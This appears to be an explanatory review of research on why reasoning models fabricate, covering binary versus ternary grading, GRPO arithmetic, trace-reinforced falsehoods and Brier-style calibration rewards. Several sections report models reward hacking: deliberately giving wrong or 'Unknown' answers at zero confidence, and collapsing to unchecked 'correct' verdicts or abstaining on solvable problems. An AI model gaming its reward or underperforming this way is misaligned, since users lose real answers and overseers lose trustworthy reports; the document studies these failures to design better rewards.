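# Rewarding calibrated confidence and abstention in reinforcement learning: does it show that models fabricate because grading rewards guessing?

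## Why might reasoning models fabricate, and how could a training experiment tell the reasons apart?

A language model fabricates when it presents a false statement as fact. The statement may be about the world, such as an invented birthday, or about the model's own conduct, such as a claim to have run a test that it never ran. Researchers more often call this "hallucination", but they define that word differently from paper to paper, so what counts toward a published hallucination rate also varies. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a Nature article by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives an example. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. Each confidently gave a different wrong expansion, and none said "I don't know".

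A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work before it answers. Early examples include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, may contain plans, recalled facts, tentative guesses, checks and retractions. Companies may show users the whole trace, a summary or nothing. The model generates the trace as it does any other text. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 works, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) caution against reading the trace as a transcript of the computation behind the answer.

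Researchers have not settled whether reasoning models fabricate more than other models. *PhantomBench* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, found higher rates in reasoning models than in non-reasoning ones, but moving OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from a low to a medium reasoning setting lowered its rate. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describe conflicting findings on training. One group found that a full program of supervised examples followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while another found that reinforcement learning often increases it even after supervised examples. Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found no matched comparison in which one specified change both improved a model's reasoning and made it less reliable on facts.

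Reasoning models are known to fabricate, and two explanations attribute this to how developers reward them. The guessing explanation is that training and evaluation reward a guess more than an admission of uncertainty. The trace-habit explanation is that training doesn't penalize false statements in the reasoning trace, and the habit of making them carries over into answers. Both start from the fact that the grade in training usually depends only on the final answer.

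### How reinforcement learning turns grades into behavior

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers adjust how the model behaves. For reasoning models, much of post-training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The developer collects questions whose answers a program can check, and the model writes a reasoning trace and a final answer to each one. The program checks the final answer, for instance by comparing a number with a reference value or running code against tests, and returns a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the check for mathematics "simple but brittle", since a right answer in an unexpected format can fail it.

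The simplest reward is binary grading, in which a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, including abstention (usually "I don't know"). The checking program does not read the reasoning trace. Some researchers add process rewards, which score individual reasoning steps, but Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, list rewards on the final response alone among the core features of current training recipes.

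The algorithm that matters most for the experiments is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which converts these rewards into changes in the model. For each question, the model writes a group of responses; *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses groups of eight. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Suppose two of eight responses are right and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each right response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58.

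GRPO then updates the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The update applies to both the trace and the answer. When all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that update.

### The guessing explanation

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the Nature article, compare models to students in an exam, who sometimes get a point for guessing but never for leaving a question blank. The preprint describes language models as always in "test-taking" mode, because the tests that developers care about score them this way. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of being asked for an unknown birthday. Guessing a date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning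 a point, while "I don't know" has no chance.

Binary grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.1 for guessing and 0 for abstaining. Over a thousand such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 100 points and gives about 900 false answers, while a model that always abstains scores no points and gives no false answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal under binary grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the right answer (their Observation 1). At least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above zero.

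Kalai and colleagues' argument mostly concerns the published benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Of ten influential ones they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model mark responses to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance (3 or 4 points) could still score below a fair response with factual errors (5 or 6 points). Developers choose data, methods and finished models by such scores, so the scores influence behavior even where no training run uses them as a reward. Even so, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained 52% of the time on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, although abstaining earns nothing on accuracy.

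RLVR with a binary reward applies the benchmark's scoring rule during training. GRPO provides a mechanism for the exam analogy that doesn't require the model to calculate expected scores. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, one is right, three abstain and four are wrong. The average reward is 0.125, so the right answer has an advantage of +0.875, while the abstentions and wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.125. The update makes "I don't know" less likely, just as it does each wrong answer. If no response is right, every reward is 0 and nothing changes. Binary grading can therefore make abstention less likely or leave it unchanged, but it never directly favors abstention.

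Bottman and Oblomkov derive a general form of this for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. They treat a response as a choice between two verdicts. On a given question, the expected push toward one verdict is (n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × (that verdict's expected reward minus the other's), where n is the group size and h is the current probability of that verdict. For answering versus abstaining under binary grading, the difference in expected reward is p, the probability that an attempted answer is right. The push toward answering is therefore positive whenever p is above zero and the model still sometimes answers and sometimes abstains.

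Changing the grades changes the gap. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. This is a ternary reward, one with three levels. The expected score of answering is p − λ(1 − p), which exceeds the zero for abstaining exactly when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right is above this threshold. The threshold is 1/2 when λ = 1 and 3/4 when λ = 3. Binary grading corresponds to λ = 0 and a threshold of zero. Abstaining always scores 0. The expected scores for three levels of knowledge are as follows.

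| Chance of being right | Answering, λ = 0 | Answering, λ = 1 | Answering, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The rule long predates language models. Bottman and Oblomkov trace it to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to classify. *EchoSpec* (2026), which applies a reward of this kind to agents that search for information, states the threshold in the same form. *TIAR* (2026) works out the case λ = 1 for TruthRL, a training method that uses the rewards +1, 0 and −1: an attempt is worth 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. Kalai and colleagues also give an equivalent version without penalties, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, where t is the desired threshold. A credit of 0.75 for abstaining creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for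 errors. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 beside the 0.75 threshold; its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in Nature.)

In the eight-response group above, the ternary reward with λ = 1 raises the probability of the three abstentions, which binary grading lowered. The rewards now average −0.375, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.375, each abstention +0.375 and each wrong answer −0.625.

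Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of false statements to pretraining, not to grading, and prove that errors would arise even from a training text with no mistakes in it. Their proof uses the language model as a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid, and shows that the model generates errors at least roughly twice as often as this classifier misjudges. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are the hardest. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, while it will rarely miss national capitals, which appear many times. Post-training could then teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues use binary grading to explain why post-training has not fully done so, and thus why fabrication persists. In its summary, OpenAI concedes that evaluations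 "do not directly cause" hallucinations.

### The trace-habit explanation

The rival account is that models fabricate because training also reinforces the part of the response that no one grades. Atmakuru and Goyal illustrate this with a question whose right answer is Mount Everest. In its reasoning trace, the model says the mountain is in Arizona and is 3,000 meters high, then retracts both claims. Because the final answer is correct, the checker gives a full reward, and GRPO makes the whole response more likely, including both false claims.

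Their version of the argument is the strongest so far. The advantage depends only on the final answer, so training reinforces any false claim that appears in a trace with a right answer. Reasoning models produce many such claims because developers have encouraged them to propose hypotheses and backtrack. This helps in mathematics, where a wrong branch can lead back to a right one. Recalling a fact involves no such search, so on questions of fact the exploring mostly adds false statements. The model then learns these statements as if they were facts, even if it retracts them in the next sentence. In tests on six open models, recall of reinforced falsehoods rose by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for falsehoods from questions outside the training set.

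GRPO's arithmetic should make the problem worse on hard questions. A right response has a normalized advantage of 0.58 when six of eight responses are right, but 2.65 when only one is. GRPO therefore reinforces a lucky response to a hard question most strongly, even though the response is full of false starts. Atmakuru and Goyal find the strongest memorization on the hardest questions and offer this arithmetic as a possible reason.

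Several other groups hold similar views. Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, conclude that reasoning models' hallucinations usually stem from false or unsupported claims in the chain of reasoning, even where the final answer is occasionally correct. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, attribute the more severe hallucination of reasoning models largely to the reasoning trace. They argue that rewarding only the answer can reinforce a misreading of a document, which can then lead to wrong answers to other questions about it. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, say that sparse outcome rewards encourage both overconfidence and spurious reasoning, which combines parts of each explanation.

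None of these groups has quite shown that training creates a general habit of fabricating, which the explanation requires. Atmakuru and Goyal track particular falsehoods. A model that has absorbed "Everest is in Arizona" may repeat it, but this does not make the model more likely to invent a court case or a dissertation title. They also measured recall with multiple-choice questions, and they warn that a model that picks a falsehood from a list would not necessarily volunteer it. It is plausible that reinforcing particular falsehoods makes a model fabricate more generally, but that needs separate evidence. The *PhantomBench* result counts against one simple version of the idea, that more reasoning text means more invention, but the study varied how much the models reasoned when answering, not how they were trained.

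Research surveyed by Yu and colleagues found that traces containing a wrong fact end in a right answer less often, but they note that this association does not isolate the effect of introducing the wrong fact. A hard question could produce both the wrong fact and a wrong answer. Their literature search ended in August 2026, before Atmakuru and Goyal's study appeared.

### Separating the explanations by experiment

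The fault lies in a different part of the response under each explanation, so an experimenter can change the reward for one part, keep the reward for the other the same, and count false answers afterward.

| Change to the reward | If guessing drives fabrication | If trace habits drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Give abstention more credit than a wrong answer; leave the trace ungraded | False answers fall | False answers change little |
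| Penalize false statements in the trace; leave credit for answers unchanged | False answers change little | False answers fall |

A ternary reward still gives a right answer full credit however many false claims precede it, so a habit that comes from those claims should persist. If a trace penalty is combined with binary grading of the answer, a guess is still more likely to earn a point than "I don't know", so a model that fabricates because guessing earns more reward should keep guessing.

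The guessing explanation also predicts where new abstentions should appear, which a simple before-and-after comparison would not test. Raising λ from 1 to 3 should turn answers into abstentions mainly where the model's chance of being right is between one half and three quarters. The model should still answer questions on which it has a 90% chance. If the new abstentions are spread over easy and hard questions alike, training has taught the model to say "I don't know" more often rather than to guess less. The explanation does not predict that false answers will disappear, because a model that follows the rule for λ = 1 perfectly will still answer questions on which it has a 60% chance, and will get four in ten of them wrong.

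The training runs must differ only in the reward for any of this to count as evidence. Yu and colleagues require such comparisons to start from a common base model, control the other training choices, and use the same test questions and evaluators. Comparing two finished models doesn't meet that standard, because their data, rewards and algorithms usually all differ. Much of the published disagreement about whether reasoning training raises hallucination rests on comparisons of whole training recipes.

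### Complications

A model can avoid fabricating by refusing every question, so a fall in false answers means little unless we also know the model's accuracy (the share of all questions it gets right) and coverage (the share it answers at all). OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two of its models show how differently these numbers can move. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The newer model gave almost two thirds fewer false answers and lost only two points of accuracy, but it was still wrong slightly more often than right on the questions it did answer. This comparison can't show what caused the difference, because the two models differ in far more than their rewards.

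Coverage can also drop for reasons largely unrelated to the intended threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports separate training runs that gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a credit for abstaining that varied between runs from −1 to 0. At −1, which is equivalent to binary grading, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, where abstaining scores better only if the chance of being right is below 5%, coverage fell abruptly. Raising the credit further, up to 0, where the threshold is 50%, changed coverage little.

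A proof in *EchoSpec* suggests why the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, λ, can matter so little. When some responses in a group abstain and the rest are wrong, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels λ. With two abstentions and six wrong answers, for example, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 whether the penalty is 0.01 points or 10. Standard GRPO therefore doesn't necessarily teach the model the confidence threshold set by the reward. If a model abstains far too much after such training, that is evidence against the algorithm more than against the guessing explanation.

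Training can also fail to reduce false answers even when rewarded guessing is their cause. In Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, the push contains the factor h × (1 − h), which is zero when a model always answers. A model that never writes "I don't know" during training never receives credit for it, so the new reward can't reinforce abstention. If false answers don't drop, the experimenter has to check whether the model ever abstained during training before concluding that guessing is not the cause.

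Neither intervention fully isolates one explanation. Suppose a guess usually needs one invented supporting claim in the trace, and the grader deducts 0.2 points for it. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, less than an honest abstention with a clean trace. The credit for answers hasn't changed, but the chance of being right above which guessing beats abstaining has risen from 0 to 0.2, so a fall in false answers would fit both explanations. Similarly, a ternary reward for answers changes which traces GRPO reinforces. When every guess in a group is wrong, binary grading produces no update, while a ternary reward makes the wrong responses, including their traces, less likely and the abstentions more likely. Changes in trace habits could therefore explain part of any improvement.

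Rewarding abstention may also suppress a model's learned falsehoods without removing them. Suppose training has taught a model several falsehoods through its reasoning traces, and a later reward teaches it to say "I don't know" on those topics. The model would give fewer false answers but retain the falsehoods, and it might state them again when a user insists on a best guess or a question offers no way to abstain. Counting false statements in the traces before and after the abstention training, and testing the model with abstention ruled out, would help show whether the falsehoods were removed or only suppressed.

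Both causes may well act together. Atmakuru and Goyal present their mechanism as a complement to the guessing explanation. After training had reinforced a falsehood, models became less likely to choose "None of the above" over it, by 7.23 points on average. Low abstention rates can therefore result from reinforced falsehoods as well as from guessing. If a model has both faults, each intervention should partly reduce fabrication, and the informative comparison is between the sizes of the two reductions.

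Credit for abstaining can reduce errors even if a lack of that credit didn't cause them, just as a drug can lower a fever that wasn't caused by a lack of the drug. Kalai and colleagues themselves say the errors originate in pretraining. To show that a reward produces false statements, an experiment has to start with a model that behaves honestly and then reward it for doing otherwise.

Bottman and Oblomkov did something close to this. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program contains a bug. The checker can confirm a bug if the model supplies an input on which the program fails, but the model is rewarded for the verdict "correct" without any check. They compared the guaranteed reward for the unchecked verdict with the expected reward for an honest attempt, across seven settings that also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model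 ended up giving honest verdicts on at most a fifth of the relevant cases. No run collapsed when the honest attempt had the higher expected reward at the start. In six of the seven settings, they found a reward scheme less favorable to honest attempts under which every run collapsed. In the mathematics setting, the guaranteed reward was for "I don't know", so a collapsed model had stopped answering problems it could often solve.

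## How does a Brier-style reward make honest confidence pay?

Under a ternary reward, a model chooses between answering and abstaining. In another approach, the model answers every question and states how likely its answer is to be right, and the reward depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. A wrong birthday marked "10% confident" misleads a reader far less than the same birthday stated as fact. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reward of this kind, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes a reasoning trace, an answer, a short analysis of its uncertainty, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

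### Proper scoring rules

Such a reward needs a score for the stated confidence that doesn't encourage the model to exaggerate or understate it. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if its expected value is best when the stated confidence, q, equals the true probability of being right, p. (Any particular answer is simply right or wrong, so p here describes the model's own uncertainty.)

Glenn Brier published the score now named after him in 1950, in a paper on weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The expected score is

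p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

On the right-hand side only (q − p)² depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when q = p.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Without the squaring, an answer with p = 0.3 has an expected score of 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 0. A model would do best to report 0% for every answer that is less than 50% likely to be right and 100% for every answer that is more than 50% likely to be right.

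The other common proper scoring rule is log loss, where the penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%. It has no upper limit, which causes problems in training.

### The reward and its expected value

Damani and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score in every case. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². On average the model gets

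p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The best report is again q = p, which earns p². For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the possible reports compare as follows.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

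The reward also encourages the model to choose the answer most likely to be correct. With honest confidence, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p², which rises with p. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct therefore has an expected reward of 0.09, compared with 0.04 for one with a 20% chance. Damani and colleagues prove both properties in their Theorem 1.

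Guessing still scores higher than abstaining under this reward. If the checker marks "I don't know" as wrong, a model that says it with zero confidence earns 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earns 0.01 on average. Binary grading gives the same guess an average of 0.1 however confident the model sounds, but under this reward a model that claims 90% confidence in it loses 0.63 on average. In theory, then, training with this reward should produce guesses with honest confidence labels, and a user or a piece of software can withhold those below a chosen confidence.

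### How small changes reward deliberate failure

For a given answer, a proper scoring rule gives the model the highest average reward when it reports its true confidence, but the model also chooses the answer. It can give one that is certain to be wrong and report zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. Under the reward above, this earns 0, less than the average for an honest attempt with some chance of success. The difference is small when that chance is low, and modest changes to the formula can make the deliberately wrong answer score higher.

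Suppose a designer who cares a lot about calibration doubles the Brier term. An honest attempt now earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which at p = 0.3 is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still earns 0, so it gets a higher reward than an honest attempt whenever the model's chance of being right is below one half. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. The model doesn't have to lie to do it, because if the checker gives no credit for abstaining, "Unknown" with zero confidence also earns 0.

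A Brier score with no correctness term has the same fault in a more extreme form. An honest attempt earns −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 at p = 0.3 and still slightly negative at p = 0.99. Deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence earns 0, and an honest attempt matches that only when the model is certain its answer is correct.

Log loss fails even with a 1-point bonus for being right. An attempt with an honestly reported 0.3 chance of being right then averages 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, and trying scores better than deliberately failing only when the chance of being right is above about 65%. A larger bonus lowers that threshold but can't bring it to zero. When a model honestly reports a tiny chance of being right and turns out to be right, log loss gives it a large penalty, which exceeds any fixed bonus once the reported chance is small enough.

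Damani and colleagues tested the log-loss version on a toy task in which a model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. It soon did so almost every time, ending with zero accuracy and a perfect calibration score. With the Brier version, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, the log-loss version did not collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% for the Brier version. When they dropped the correctness term and kept only the Brier score, a model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions fell to zero accuracy and gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

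Another remedy is to stop the confidence score from affecting the answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses log loss with no correctness term, but the model writes its answer first and training then treats that answer as fixed. Training reinforces only the words that state the confidence, so the model gains nothing by making its answer worse. This training also cannot improve the answers.

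### Which rewards can a model not game?

Tan and colleagues worked out general conditions for a reward to be safe. Suppose a right answer given with confidence q earns f(q) and a wrong one earns g(q). Honest reporting must be optimal, which requires q·f′(q) + (1 − q)·g′(q) = 0. This means that, at an honest report, the expected gain from claiming slightly more confidence on right answers cancels the expected loss on wrong ones. As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer must never fall and the reward for a wrong answer must never rise. At confidence near zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

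The requirement at zero confidence rules out deliberate failure. Tan and colleagues show that an honest model's expected reward changes with its chance of success, p, at a rate of f(p) − g(p), the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at that confidence. This difference is smallest at zero confidence, so if it isn't negative there, it isn't negative anywhere, and a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

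A reward passes this check if a right answer at zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, both earn 0, so it just passes. If the Brier term is doubled, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one still earns 0, so the reward fails. With a weight of k on the Brier term, the right answer earns 1 − k, so the largest weight that passes is 1. Binary grading also passes, but only in the weak sense that honest confidence earns no less than any other number, since the number has no effect on the reward.

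The Brier-log hybrid, which gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, also passes. Tan and colleagues credit it to *BAS* (2026), a paper on evaluating models' confidence with a score that penalizes overconfident errors especially heavily. *BAS* found that models with similar calibration error can differ greatly on this score because of a few very confident mistakes.

### What happened in training

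Tan and colleagues trained small models with these rewards. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct on BigMath, on the harder mathematics set DeepMath-103K, on HotpotQA, and on a modified HotpotQA that removes two of the ten source passages from each question. In the easy third of questions, both removed passages are irrelevant. In the medium third, one is relevant. In the hard third, both are relevant, so the model has to rely on what it already knows. They also trained Qwen 3 (4B) on DeepMath and the modified HotpotQA, and Gemma 4 (E2B) Instruct on only the modified HotpotQA. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which earlier research had linked to miscalibrated confidence.

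The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 after training, in percent. An honest attempt earns more than deliberate failure when the chance of being right exceeds the value in the second column.

| Reward | Effort pays above | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary grading | 0% | 67.4 | 42.4 | 65.7 | 42.0 |
| Damani and colleagues | 0% | 66.8 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 41.7 |
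| Brier-log hybrid | 0% | 66.8 | 26.4 | 64.4 | 40.1 |
| Doubled Brier term | 50% | 67.1 | 0.0 | 65.1 | 28.6 |
| Correctness bonus with log loss | 65% | 63.4 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 9.5 |
| Brier score alone | never | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log loss alone | never | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the reward had no correctness term, the model stopped giving correct answers on all four datasets, as the theory predicts. Calibration figures alone would not reveal this failure. On BigMath, the model trained on the Brier score alone had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.005, compared with 0.024 under the reward of Damani and colleagues and 0.317 under binary grading. Its ECE was low because it was almost always wrong and reported very low confidence.

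Doubling the Brier term had a more selective effect. On the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 was less accurate than under binary grading at every difficulty level: 53.0% against 62.7% on easy questions, 23.2% against 42.5% on medium ones, and 9.6% against 21.0% on hard ones. It lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, although the drop in percentage points was largest on medium questions. Qwen 3 (4B) similarly lost almost none of its right answers on easy questions and about a third on hard ones. By the end of training, Qwen 2.5 sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. Both models therefore gave up mostly where guessing had come to lower the expected reward, as they should if they respond to the value of guessing.

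The theory did less well at predicting where the problem would appear. On the hardest third of BigMath, Qwen 2.5 answered about 32% of questions correctly under both binary grading and the doubled Brier term. Deliberate failure should have earned more reward on most of these questions, but the model kept trying. On DeepMath, it gave up even on easy questions, more than half of which it could learn to answer under binary grading. Low initial accuracy may have contributed. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered only 16% of DeepMath questions correctly, so failure at first earned more reward on almost all of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because initial accuracy was similar on BigMath (25%) and the modified HotpotQA (28%), yet the model later lost far more accuracy on HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking appears to future work.

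Log loss can be safe in practice if its weight is small. With a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum confidence of about 0.5%, a wrong answer would get a higher reward than a correct one only at confidences lower than the model can report. With these settings, Qwen 2.5 scored 43.3% on DeepMath, slightly better than under binary grading.

The conditions describe which behavior earns the most reward, but training doesn't always find it. The Brier-log hybrid meets every condition, so the model never gains by failing deliberately, yet it lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 16 percentage points. The size of the incentives may explain the drop. Before reinforcement learning, the model's average stated confidence on DeepMath was about 93%. A wrong answer at that confidence loses 1.7 points under the hybrid, twice as much as under the reward of Damani and colleagues. An honest attempt with a 16% chance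 of success earns only about 0.013 points on average, half as much as under their reward. The model may have learned to avoid the large losses before it learned to earn these small gains.

Safe rewards also differ in whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, a model with a 50% chance of being right loses an average of 0.04 in reward by stating either 70% or 30% instead of 50%. Under the hybrid, it loses 0.055 by stating 70% and 0.032 by stating 30%, so a model that is unsure of its chances should err toward lower confidence. Tan and colleagues ordered a series of such rewards from those that favor overconfidence to those that favor underconfidence, and the trained models mostly followed that order. On BigMath, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 points under binary grading, 2 points under the reward of Damani and colleagues,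 and half a point under the hybrid.

### Confidence rewards as averages of abstention penalties

A confidence reward can be derived from a ternary reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a ternary reward that depends on a threshold t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention 2t − 1, so answering has the higher expected reward exactly when the chance of being right is above t.

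Now suppose the model states a confidence q, and the rule is applied at every threshold t from 0 to 1. The response counts as an answer where t is below q and as an abstention where t is above it. The reward is the average over all thresholds. For q = 0.3, the response counts as an answer at 30% of the thresholds and earns the abstention credit at the other 70%, where that credit averages 0.3. A right answer therefore gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and a wrong one gets 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.09. These match the figures in the first table of this section, and for every q the average equals the reward of Damani and colleagues exactly.

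Tan and colleagues prove a more general result from the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues, under which an answer threshold of t corresponds to a penalty λ of t/(1 − t). They allow some thresholds to count more than others, with a weight w(t). A right answer at confidence q then earns the total weight of the thresholds below q, and a wrong answer loses the weighted penalties over the same range:

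f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt,  g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt.

Any nonnegative weights with a finite total below each q give a reward that meets their conditions. Equal weights produce the Brier-log hybrid, which penalizes confident errors so heavily because the penalty reaches 99 points at a threshold of 0.99 and keeps growing. The weight 2(1 − t), which shrinks as the penalty grows, produces the reward of Damani and colleagues.

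Conversely, every reward that meets the conditions is a weighted average of this kind, plus a constant for right answers and an equal or smaller one for wrong answers. Binary grading has only the constant for right answers and puts no weight on any threshold above zero. Training for calibrated confidence and training with abstention penalties therefore use the same incentive. A ternary reward with a fixed λ applies it at one threshold, and a confidence reward applies it at many.

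With λ = 1, a ternary reward gives the model no reason to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% chance. One alternative is to vary the threshold during training and state it in the prompt. When Wu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems, the refusal rate hardly changed with the stated threshold, and the model refused too often even when the prompt set no penalty for errors. They then trained the model to state a confidence and applied the threshold to that number afterward.

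## Does training for calibrated confidence reduce false answers?

In theory, RLCR, the reward proposed by Damani and colleagues, should lead a model to keep guessing but report calibrated confidence in its guesses. Their experiments roughly matched this. The model gave false answers about as often as one trained with binary grading, but it no longer gave them all with full confidence.

### The main experiment

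Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with binary grading and another with the RLCR reward, both on 20,000 questions from the modified HotpotQA, which leaves out evidence that many of the questions require. They then tested both copies on HotpotQA with all the evidence present, on new questions from the modified version, and on six datasets not used in training: TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual recall), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), and GSM8K and MATH-500 (mathematics).

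The test procedure pressed both copies for an answer to every question, so the share of false answers below is 100% minus accuracy.

| Test | False answers, binary grading | False answers, RLCR | ECE, binary grading | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.0% | 37.9% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Modified HotpotQA | 54.0% | 55.6% | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| TriviaQA | 37.8% | 39.2% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| SimpleQA | 87.6% | 87.9% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
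| CommonsenseQA | 9.2% | 8.7% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| GPQA | 60.5% | 58.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| GSM8K | 19.9% | 13.7% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| MATH-500 | 61.4% | 54.6% | 0.61 | 0.19 |

On HotpotQA, accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with binary grading. Across the six unfamiliar datasets, RLCR averaged 56.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.21, compared with 53.9% and 0.46 for binary grading. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the two mathematics sets. On MATH-500, binary grading lowered accuracy from the original model's 46.8% to 38.6%, and RLCR largely avoided that loss. On TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the two tests closest to the invented birthday, RLCR gave slightly more false answers than binary grading, though the differences are within the margin of error.

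With binary grading, ECE matches the share of false answers in every row. This happens when a model claims nearly 100% confidence in every answer, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is then its error rate. The model's ECE was already 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.40 on the unfamiliar datasets before any reinforcement learning, so binary grading did not create this overconfidence. Binary grading lowered ECE to 0.37 on HotpotQA, mainly by making more answers right, and raised it to 0.46 on the unfamiliar datasets. This fits the claim of Kalai and colleagues that such grading fails to remove a fault that comes from pretraining.

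The RLCR-trained model's confidence was far from accurate outside its training task. On SimpleQA it was off by 34 points on average, nearly all from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA the model was right 91% of the time but understated its chances by about 30 points. The binary-graded copy looked well calibrated there only because it was nearly certain of every answer and the test was easy.

The RLCR copy also learned to write an analysis of its uncertainty, while the binary-graded copy was asked for a confidence only at test time. Damani and colleagues therefore tried each copy with the other's format. On HotpotQA, the RLCR copy's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 without the analysis, and the binary-graded copy's fell from 0.37 to 0.34 with it, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. Results on HotpotQA were similar for two other models. RLCR lowered their accuracy by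 less than one point and reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

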